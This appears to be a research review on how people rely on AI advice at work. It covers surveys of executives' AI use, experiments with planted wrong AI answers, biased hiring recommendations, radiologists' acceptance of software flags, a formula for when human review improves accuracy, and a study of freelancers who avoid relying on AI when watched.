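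### How much executives use AI

Many senior executives hardly use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The popular version of the finding, which Fortune (2026) gave as nearly 70% using AI for less than an hour a week, is about right.

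This sample of executives is better than that of any other survey in this section. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys. In the United States and the United Kingdom, staff telephoned people to confirm their position and company before letting them join, and participants received no payment. Yotzov and colleagues explain that paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups such as executives can attract many impostors, as many as 80% of respondents in one study they cite.

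The hours executives report using AI make some of the more dramatic claims about leaders hard to believe. UK executives in the central-bank survey used it for an average of 1.4 hours a week, or about 17 minutes a working day. Confluent found that 62% of UK leaders said they use AI for most of their decisions, which seems unlikely at that level of use unless they typically ask it a very quick question. In a survey by the training company Section, reported by People Matters, 19% of executives thought AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, against 2% of non-managers. But only 7% of executives in the central-bank surveys even used AI for more than five hours a week.

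Charter's results hold up better because Charter surveyed only people who use AI. If 28% of executives don't use AI and the rest answer as Charter's did, about 24% of all executives would trust AI over their own judgment. If a quarter of ordinary workers don't use it, as in Resume Now's survey, the equivalent figure for them is about 12%. After this rough adjustment, leaders are still twice as likely to say they trust AI over their own judgment, though the surveys define an executive differently.

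Executives' low use of AI may partly explain their trust in it. Someone who asks an AI for a summary once a week sees few of its mistakes and may judge it mostly by how fluent its answers are. It is also plausible that a minority of heavy users account for most of the trust. Deciding between these explanations would require a survey that compares each executive's hours of use with their trust in AI.

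In a column on Bloom's findings, Charter concluded that the people most accountable for AI are often the least experienced in using it. The data give only modest support for this. US employees averaged 1.8 hours a week and US executives 1.7. Employees reported the time they had spent on generative AI in the previous week, whereas executives estimated their use of any AI in a typical week. Because the questions differed, the six-minute gap doesn't show that employees use AI more.

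In the UK, the share of executives who never used AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, and executives' average use grew by about half. By the time Charter ran its survey in August 2026, executives were probably using AI more than these figures show.

### What leaders' worry about staff may reflect

The simplest explanation is that leaders are right about their staff. Half of GoTo's employees said they relied too much on AI, and more than half of those in the KPMG and Melbourne study had made mistakes by not checking its output. Leaders can trust AI more than their staff do and still be right to worry about staff relying on it too much. At Charter's rates, a company with 20 executives and 1,000 individual contributors would have six or seven executives and 163 individual contributors who trust AI over their own judgment.

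Many employees, however, avoid AI. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026) reports a survey by the software company WalkMe in which 54% of employees had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. The youngest staff are not obviously the most trusting, either. Batchelder cites a Gallup study in which 69% of Generation Z workers trusted work done without AI more than work done with it. Elliott says Charter found sharper differences by career stage than by age.

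Leaders may also be projecting their own habits onto employees. A manager who has caught herself accepting an AI's answer against her better judgment could assume that her team does the same. Charter's results are consistent with this explanation but are not evidence for it. They might even count against it, since people who trust AI over themselves may see nothing wrong with doing so. Among Charter's executives, 85% were at least somewhat optimistic about what AI would do for their organisation, compared with 56% of employees.

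Leaders' worry could instead come from the work they receive. HFS Research's *Build cognitive resilience now, or watch your workforce stop thinking* opens with a strategy session that sounds as if a chatbot wrote it and performance reviews that all find the same strengths and weaknesses. In GoTo's survey, 66% said reviewing other people's "workslop" (poor AI-generated work) created extra work for them. Rogelberg's *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (2026) describes a Wharton-led report in which young workers also thought badly of how their colleagues use AI.

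The amount of bad AI-written work that managers see is a poor guide to how often staff defer to AI, though such work is a real problem. A manager notices the report that reads as if a chatbot wrote it, but not the good one that an employee wrote with AI and then corrected, so the cases she remembers are mostly bad. The employee who sent the bad report may not have deferred to AI either. GoTo's 43% used content they already suspected was poor, which suggests haste or indifference more than misplaced trust in AI. Training employees to question AI would do little good if they already question it and send the work anyway.

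As far as self-reports can, these surveys rule out the idea that deference is mainly a habit of junior staff. They can't show whether executives' worry about employees comes from projection or from receiving poor work, because Charter asked executives about themselves, HFS asked a different set of executives about their employees, and GoTo asked about poor work without linking it to either. A survey could ask the same executives all three questions and see whether those who worry most are the ones who lean on AI themselves or the ones who receive the most workslop. Surveying executives can't establish whether the worry is accurate, because that depends on what employees do when the AI is wrong.

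## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and how often do they reject right advice?

People who consult an AI usually follow its advice even when it is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in which participants who consulted an AI adopted its wrong answers about 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave planted the wrong answers, so they knew when the AI was right. Participants rejected right answers less often than they followed wrong ones. Radiologists, recruiters and judges also reject right advice, and when an AI is very accurate, this can do more harm than following its mistakes.

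### Planted wrong answers

The experiments had 1,372 participants, some in a university laboratory and others online. Each answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first instinct. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

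An AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared next to the questions. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the tempting wrong answer, with a short, confident explanation, on about half the questions, chosen at random. It gave the right answer on the rest.

The table shows how often participants followed the assistant when they had consulted it, which they did on about half of the questions.

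| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Time-pressure experiment, no limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Time-pressure experiment, 30 seconds a question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Payment experiment, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Payment experiment, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. These average about 51%, so people with an AI that was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people without one.

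The 79.8% rate at which participants followed wrong advice overstates the harm it did, because the questions are hard and many participants would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the questions where the AI was wrong, but participants consulted the AI on only 52.8% of those questions. Assuming the AI did no harm when participants didn't consult it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations, while participants followed it in about 80. On the stricter definition of over-reliance, which counts only mistakes that the advice caused, roughly a third of the cases in which people followed a wrong answer would qualify.

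Access to the AI also made people more confident. Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those without it. This increase of about twelve points compares with about five for accuracy, and confidence did not fall reliably among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI. An employee's confidence in a decision she made with AI is therefore a poor sign that she has checked it. In the payment experiment, however, where participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, the answers they felt surer of were more likely to be right.

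### What time pressure, payment and feedback changed

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Without the AI, this limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, participants who used the AI at least twice got 71.3% of questions right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was wrong.

The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong answers. They followed right answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time before typing anything. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure increased the odds that people would follow a wrong answer rather than correct it, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a tenfold increase.

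Payment and feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each question they got right, and they learned after every question whether their answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants without the bonus or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the AI's right answers, which shows they were better at telling good advice from bad.

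Even so, wrong advice reduced accuracy more in this group. Payment and feedback raised accuracy without the AI from 42.4% to 64.2%, so participants had more right answers to lose. With wrong advice, their accuracy fell to 45.5%, a drop of nearly 19 points, compared with about 12 points for the group without bonuses. A company that motivates its staff to think harder may therefore see fewer errors overall but a larger drop in accuracy when its AI is wrong.

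Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of bonuses alone. Few jobs give feedback as quickly as the study did. A credit officer, for example, may wait years to find out whether a firm repays its loan.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave call what they found "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They counted every wrong AI answer that a participant followed as a case of it, but some participants may have tried the sum and been persuaded by the AI's answer. The experiments therefore measured over-reliance directly, but Shaw and Nave only inferred deference.

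The inference is reasonable for some participants, since the improvement with payment and feedback suggests that many people could have caught the errors if they had tried. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to follow them, though this may be because they checked more or because they already knew the answer.

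The size of the effect may not carry over to the office. The questions were designed to trick people, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones people find tempting. Participants also had little at stake and saw the tool for only one session, so they couldn't learn its weaknesses the way an officer could after two years of seeing the same AI make mistakes about seasonal businesses.

### Shortlists from a biased AI

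In some decisions, following the AI does harm when repeated, even though it is not a mistake in any single case. The University of Washington (2025) reported such a result from a hiring experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to show whether participants were paying attention.

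Each participant made a shortlist without AI, then three more with recommendations from a simulated system, one set neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied the preferences they had measured in three real language models. The severely biased system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Since participants had to pick three people, a shortlist of qualified candidates always had two from one group and one from the other. For high-status jobs, white candidates were in the majority on about 49% of shortlists, both without AI and with neutral recommendations. That rose to 90% when the AI was severely biased towards white candidates and fell to 9% when it was severely biased towards the other group. With moderate bias, participants' shortlists favoured white candidates almost exactly as often as the AI's recommendations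 did (75% and about 74%).

These percentages describe which group had the majority on a shortlist, not each group's share of places. Even under severe bias, the third place normally went to a candidate from the group the AI rejected. The bias would still matter a great deal to employers and applicants, because it moved a place from one group to the other on most shortlists.

The candidates were equally good, so nobody who followed the AI chose a worse one, and a company that counted mistakes would have found none. Using the AI's recommendation to break a tie looks harmless on each shortlist, and a company can only see the discrimination by comparing many shortlists. Having people review each shortlist separately does not provide that comparison, and in this experiment it barely reduced the bias.

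A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor still shifted heavily towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured those candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to their decisions shifted by about 4 percentage points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by about 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Both comparisons were exploratory.

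The participants were online volunteers, most with little or no hiring experience. Experience made no detectable difference to the results, but a professional recruiter who had an hour and could make phone calls might find reasons to prefer one candidate that nobody could find in four minutes. The results apply best to quick screening, where companies are also most likely to use such tools.

### Consultants and GPT-4

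In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on professionals, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Some had GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and others had no AI. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as thinking up new products and writing marketing copy, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored over 40% higher.

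The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the best growth prospects. A spreadsheet of sales figures seemed to give the answer, but notes from interviews with managers showed that this answer was wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also been trained to use it. Teaching people what a tool can do may also make them more inclined to trust its output.

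Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, cite the experiment as evidence that performance may fall when people use AI on tasks beyond its abilities. The principle still holds, but the BCG task is out of date as an example because today's models would probably notice the conflict between a spreadsheet and a few pages of notes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. That is a problem for employees, who have to judge a tool's current limits but may have learned them from a version that has since been replaced.

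### When professionals reject good advice

The most detailed evidence of under-reliance comes from a study in which Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice. Participants in that experiment also held on to their first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

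The radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same image. If a doctor and the software both identify a shadow on an X-ray as pneumonia, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests. A person who gives an AI too little weight when it disagrees with her can therefore still be too confident when it agrees.

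Martin (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. Radiologists who know which of their own readings are likely to be wrong can better judge when to follow the AI's advice.

Radiologists' behaviour in hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and more than 117,000 scans while a large US health system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% in the second.

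Doctors may well be right to reject a flag, so the fall from 30% to 12% does not necessarily mean they overcame an unreasonable distrust. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a review in which tools of this kind caught 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of the scans without one. If 150 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a clot, such a tool would flag 132 of them and 119 patients without a clot, so nearly half of its flags would be false. Of the 749 scans it cleared, 18 (about 2%) would contain a clot.

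On those assumptions, radiologists should reject flags much more often than clearances, and they did. They rejected too few flags if the hospital's software was no better than the tools in the review, but the 30% they rejected may have been too many if it was much better, which is plausible for a product in clinical use. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that the fall could reflect either learning or automation bias. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced, which suggests that neither did dramatic harm.

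Radiologists also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none, even after years of use, and they can't all have been relying on the software appropriately unless their patients were very different. Agreement with the software was 91% among radiologists who looked at a moderate share of the alerts, compared with 81% among both those who rarely looked and those who looked most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the software and those who looked most often were checking it carefully, although the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

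The clearest evidence about recruiters concerns a simpler technology. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that used a computerised test to score applicants for service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. If these managers had known something useful about the applicants that the test missed, the workers they hired against its recommendations should have stayed at least as long.

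Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), studied US judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have.

### Why experts stop listening

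Overconfidence is one explanation for this under-reliance, and tiredness is another. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people consistently sound AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the session went on. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they can't have been reacting to its mistakes. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing someone else's view with one's own.

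They also cite a field study of three hospital departments. In two of them, radiologists found this effort so burdensome that they stopped using the AI's results. People may also reject good advice for social reasons. David Almog found that freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork relied less on an AI when an evaluator could see them doing so.

Experts are sometimes right to ignore an AI. Ni and colleagues studied customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave some agents, chosen at random, an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested replies. Agents with the lowest ratings improved the most. The top fifth received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem.

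This may have happened because the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well for the top agents, not necessarily because its advice was bad. When they used it in a chat, they spent more time away from that chat and took longer to reply. A manager who saw the best agents ignoring the assistant might accuse them of under-reliance when they were protecting their results.

### Are people and AI better together?

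The largest summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

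The average combines gains and losses. Adding AI improved people's results where they were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened the AI's results where the AI was better. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, while tasks where people created something, such as a text, tended to show gains. The result for creation tasks is less certain because far fewer experiments tested them.

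Most of these experiments predate current AI models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more decisions become the kind where the experiments found that human involvement lowered accuracy. This would happen even if people's judgment had not changed since 2023.

### When checking helps

A little algebra shows why. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer is right. Let *h* be the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils by changing them. The accuracy of the two together is:

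*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The first part counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones she repairs. If she accepted everything, accuracy would simply be *a*. Checking therefore helps only if she repairs more answers than she spoils, which means that (1 − *a*)*h* has to be larger than *af*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose the bank's credit officer catches half of the AI's errors and rejects one in twenty of its right answers, which is good by the standards of the experiments above. Her *h* is 0.5, her *f* is 0.05, and the ratio *h*/*f* is 10.

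| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with the officer's review | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | +22.5 |
| 80% | 86% | +6 |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 95% | 92.75% | −2.25 |
| 99% | 94.55% | −4.45 |

Her review stops helping once the AI is right in more than about 91% of cases. She is equally skilled in every row, but as the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. At 95%, she fixes 25 of every 1,000 recommendations and spoils 47 or 48.

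When the AI is this accurate, avoiding false alarms matters far more than catching more errors. Reducing *f* by one percentage point adds 9.5 correct decisions per 1,000, while raising *h* by one point adds only 0.5. If the officer wrongly overturned one right answer in a hundred instead of one in twenty, her review would raise accuracy from 95% to 96.55%. Encouraging staff to challenge AI more often could easily lower accuracy, because they will probably overturn more right answers as well as catch more errors.

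Shaw and Nave's results give rough values for *f* and *h*. In their payment experiment, people without bonuses or feedback who used the AI at least twice got 77.2% of questions right when the AI was right and 26.8% when it was wrong. That makes *f* about 0.23 and *h* about 0.27, so they would have done better by copying any AI that was right more than 54% of the time. With bonuses and feedback, this threshold rises to about 73%. Some of the right answers counted in *f* were ones people never asked to see, but ignoring a right answer lowers their score as much as rejecting it.

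The formula treats *h* as fixed, but it probably falls as the AI improves. A better system's remaining errors are likely to be the difficult ones, and people also pay less attention. Ni and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in less effort when their AI was better. A bank that measures what share of AI errors its officers catch this year shouldn't assume they will catch the same share after the next upgrade.

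### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which few organisations would want. If letting an AI error through causes a loss of *C* and changing a right answer to a wrong one causes a loss of *D*, checking is worthwhile when *h*/*f* is greater than (*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (*D*/*C*). The greater the loss from the AI's errors compared with the reviewer's, the less precise the reviewer needs to be.

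Suppose the bank loses $50,000 on a bad loan and earns $5,000 on a good one. The AI recommends approving 1,000 applications and is right about 950 of them. With the same skill as before, the officer stops 25 bad loans, saving $1.25 million, and turns away 47.5 good ones on average, forgoing about $240,000. Her review lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.75% but leaves the bank about $1 million better off.

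Now suppose the AI recommends declining 1,000 applications and is again right about 950. She approves 25 sound firms, worth $125,000 to the bank, and 47.5 firms that can't repay, which cost it nearly $2.4 million. On these figures, the bank should have her review the AI's approvals but not its refusals.

The refused firms might disagree, since the bank's accounts leave out each firm's strong interest in a second look. They may also complain that nobody took ownership of the decision if no person considered their application. The calculation shows whether checking reduces the cost of errors for whoever does the calculation, and a regulator using different costs could reasonably require reviews that the bank would rather skip.

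Reviewing also takes the officer's time. At $100 per file, checking 1,000 approvals costs another $100,000. That is easily worth paying in this example, but it would not be if a typical loan were worth a few hundred dollars. Looking at an AI's suggestions may also make people do other work less well, as the case of Alibaba's best agents suggests.

### One job, many accuracies

An AI's accuracy varies by task, even within one person's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents did on tasks its researchers gave them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

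A reviewer as skilled at checking as the credit officer would raise success from 79% to about 86% on monitoring and from 25% to about 61% on inference code, a gain more than five times as large. The difference might be smaller in practice, because complicated code is harder to check than a yes-or-no recommendation, and a reviewer who finds a fault may not be able to fix it.

The 46% average would be a bad guide to either monitoring or inference code. A researcher who used agents only for monitoring would learn, correctly, that they were usually right. If she then had them work on inference code and reviewed it just as lightly, she would over-rely on them. Someone who started with the code might learn to distrust the agents and waste hours redoing good monitoring work, and neither person would have to be careless or timid to make these mistakes.

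The bank has the same problem with its loans. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of 800 routine applications and 83% of 200 difficult ones, such as those from new firms with short accounts, which makes it right on 95% of all 1,000. If the officer checks every file, accuracy falls to 92.75%. If she checks only the difficult files, it rises to about 95.9%, and she does a fifth of the work. The bank has to know which files are difficult before anyone decides them. It can learn this by sorting its past loans by type and counting the AI's errors in each.

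## Does fear of being judged lead employees to defer to AI?

Fear of being judged can make employees rely on AI more or less, depending on what they expect to be judged for. In the best experiment on the subject, freelancers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see how often they did so, and their work got worse. HFS Research proposed that fear makes employees defer more, but its survey can't show whether fearful employees defer more than others. Fear could also lead to deference more directly than HFS described, because people who are afraid to admit that they don't know something may ask an AI instead of a colleague.

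### The chain that HFS proposed

According to HFS Research, employees who fear being judged find it risky to experiment with AI. Because they don't experiment, they never develop judgment about AI, and without judgment they don't gain confidence. The firm wrote that "when confidence stays low, employees defer to AI rather than challenge it".

This could easily happen at the bank. Suppose the credit officer wants to test a new AI tool on old loan files to see where it goes wrong, but doesn't because a failed trial would look bad. A year later she still doesn't know which kinds of firm it assesses wrongly, so when it recommends a loan she has doubts about, she defers to it.

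HFS supports the first step with three figures, all supplied by executives: 52% of employees feel safe trying new things with AI, 72% fear being judged if experiments fail, and 40% understand the boundaries of safe experimentation. HFS has not published the question wording, so an executive who agreed that employees fear judgment may have meant most of her staff or only some.

The first two figures are compatible, because a company can encourage everyone to try AI and still judge those whose trials fail. If both figures describe the same group of people, at least 24% feel safe trying AI but still fear being judged if it goes badly.

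When executives described to HFS how employees feel about using AI, 17% chose "hesitant" and 12% chose "fearful", which HFS explained as actively avoiding AI. This result fits the chain less well, because employees who avoid AI can't defer to it. HFS also reported that 43% of executives found AI imposter syndrome common or widespread, and concluded that self-doubt was slowing adoption. In HFS's account, then, a lack of confidence makes people both use AI too little and defer to it too much.

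Both could be true if employees avoid optional tools but follow the ones they have to use. The credit officer can ignore a chatbot but not a recommendation that appears on every loan file. The chain from fear of being judged to deference is therefore most plausible for AI that an employer builds into the work, a distinction HFS did not make.

### Why separate totals cannot establish the chain

HFS reported that 72% fear being judged and that 46% of executives are concerned about over-reliance. If both figures are shares of the same 505 executives, at least 18% gave both answers, because the figures add up to 118%, and at most 46% did, because only 46% were concerned about over-reliance. If the two answers were unrelated, about 33% would have given both (0.72 × 0.46).

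| Executives who gave both answers | Concerned about reliance, among those who reported fear | Concerned about reliance, among the rest | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 25% | 100% | Strongly negative |
| 33% | 46% | 46% | None |
| 46% | 64% | 0% | Strongly positive |

The published totals fit every row equally well. In the first row, executives who saw fear among their staff were the least likely to worry about over-reliance. HFS could find out which row is closest to the truth by counting the executives who gave both answers, but its online report doesn't give that count.

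Even the largest possible overlap between executives who reported fear and those who reported over-reliance would be weak evidence that fear of being judged leads employees to defer to AI. A pessimistic executive might agree with any negative statement about her staff. Each executive was also answering about the whole organisation, so the fearful employees could be in marketing and the over-reliant ones in the legal department.

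Another problem is that the chain has four links, from fear to experimenting, to judgment, to confidence and then to deference. If each stage had a correlation of 0.5 with the next, which is strong for research on behaviour, and nothing else connected them, the correlation between fear and deference would be only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. A company could then remove most of the fear and see hardly any change in deference.

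### Other explanations for the same pattern

Deference to AI might come before the fear of being judged. An officer who lets the AI read the accounts for two years may lose the skill of reading them herself, and then her confidence. HR Dive (2026) reports that workers in GoTo's survey who depended too much on AI worried that their skills had weakened, and that 46% of the Generation Z workers said relying on it had made them less intelligent. In Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026), Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, points to research suggesting that AI use can reduce workers' self-confidence.

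Fear would then come last, after the loss of skill, because an officer who can no longer explain a set of accounts has good reason to dread questions about them. Making it feel safer to experiment with AI would not restore her skill, and might lead her to use AI even more.

Unclear authority could also cause both fear and deference. Only 26% of the executives HFS surveyed said that human judgment prevails when it conflicts with an AI's recommendation. If a bank has never told its officers whether they may overrule the AI, they may follow it to be safe and still worry about being blamed whatever they do. Fear and deference would then be common in the same organisations even if neither caused the other. A written rule on overruling the AI might reduce both, but reassurance about failed experiments would not clarify the officers' authority.

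All of these explanations predict that fear and deference will appear together, so a larger survey of executives could not distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same employees over time, or change how much reason employees have to fear being judged and see whether their deference to AI changes.

### Three different fears

"Being judged" can refer to at least three things that an employee might worry about. They should affect reliance in different ways.

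| What the employee fears | What she is likely to do | Expected effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A failed experiment with AI | Avoid trying AI tools | Less at first, possibly more later if she never learns their weaknesses |
| Being seen to lean on AI | Reject its advice, or hide that she used it | Less where others can see it, possibly no change where they can't |
| Admitting that she doesn't know something | Ask AI instead of a colleague | More |

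HFS's chain begins with the fear of a failed experiment, but the best experimental evidence is about the fear of being seen to rely on AI.

### When an evaluator can see reliance

That evidence comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork for a 30-minute job that paid $10. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and keyboard. For each image, they chose an answer and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their own answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

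The freelancers also knew that a human resources (HR) specialist would score them, and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. Almog randomly divided the freelancers into three groups of about 150. For one group, the specialist would see only each worker's accuracy. For the other two, she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. One of these two groups also learned that Almog had assured the specialist of their good records on Upwork.

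Almog told all the workers that the specialist would consider only how accurate they were likely to be when repeating the same task with the same AI. Workers who wanted the second job should therefore have tried to get as many images right as possible, whether or not the specialist could see their reliance on the AI. The table combines the two groups whose reliance was visible because they behaved almost identically.

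| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The differences in switching and final accuracy are too large to be due to chance, but the small difference in first answers could be. For every 100 more recommendations workers rejected, they lost a net 63 or so correct answers (accuracy fell by 2.7 points and switching by 4.3).

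Workers whose reliance was visible did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right. When Almog simulated randomly rejecting 14% of the recommendations that the hidden group had accepted, that group's accuracy fell to almost exactly the level of the visible groups. The visible groups therefore probably accepted fewer wrong recommendations as well as fewer right ones. An executive who looked only at over-reliance might see this as an improvement, even though accuracy was lower.

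Both groups already relied too little on the AI. Accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 85%, and no worker was as accurate as the AI when working alone. With a less accurate AI, the same fear of being judged might have done no harm. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the AI was wrong half the time, rejecting its advice more often would have reduced people's accuracy much less.

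### The price of looking dependent

Almog explains the workers' behaviour with a simple model. Let *p* be a worker's confidence that her first answer is right, and let *κ* (the Greek letter kappa) be the chance that the AI is right. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, the worker should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*, which is 85% here. If the evaluator also sees reliance and dislikes it, the worker should switch only when *p* is below:

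*κ* − *λ*

Here *λ* (lambda) is the penalty for relying on the AI, measured in points of accuracy.

A later part of the study gives a rough value for *λ*. Almog showed 93 returning workers the accuracy and reliance of 20 others and asked them to score each one. The scorers' pay depended partly on their eventual partner's accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered the score slightly more than getting one more answer wrong.

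With a *λ* of 36 points, the switching threshold falls from 85% to 49%. A worker who was 60% sure of an answer would therefore keep it, even though the AI was right 85% of the time. In practice, switching fell only modestly, perhaps because workers were less than 49% sure of most of the answers that differed from the AI's.

The penalty is partly rational. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched answers less often must have got more right on her own, which suggests skill. But that skill mattered little in this job, because the AI would also be available next time.

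*λ* can also be negative. If a manager rewards reliance on the AI by 10 points, the confidence an employee needs to keep her own answer rises to 95%, so an employee who is 90% sure will drop hers for that of an AI that is right 85% of the time. She would then be deferring because of how she wants to look, as HFS feared, even though she lacks neither practice nor confidence. Almog's model predicts that accuracy falls whether *λ* is positive or negative.

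The experiment also tested what workers thought their reliance on AI would reveal. After the task, they chose whether their public feedback would include a sentence praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Of the workers whose reliance was hidden, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those who learned that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more than average.

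Almog concludes that workers fear looking unsure of their own judgment. His instructions may have influenced the results, since they warned the second set of workers that heavy reliance might concern future employers. Effort also remained the most popular choice in every group. But in a later questionnaire, 284 workers rated confidence in one's judgment as the least important of the three qualities to show employers in general, and the most important in work with AI.

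HFS expects people who lack confidence to defer to AI, which is the last step in its causal chain, but Almog's workers deferred less because they did not want to seem to lack confidence. Both effects could occur in the same person. For example, an officer who privately doubts her judgment may follow the AI when alone but overrule it in front of her manager to appear confident.

Workers who knew that the specialist had heard about their good records cut their reliance on AI as much as those who did not. Many explained that hearing about their records had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. In a companion study on another platform, Almog found that people relied less on AI when others could see them using it, even if the observers' opinions had no effect on their pay.

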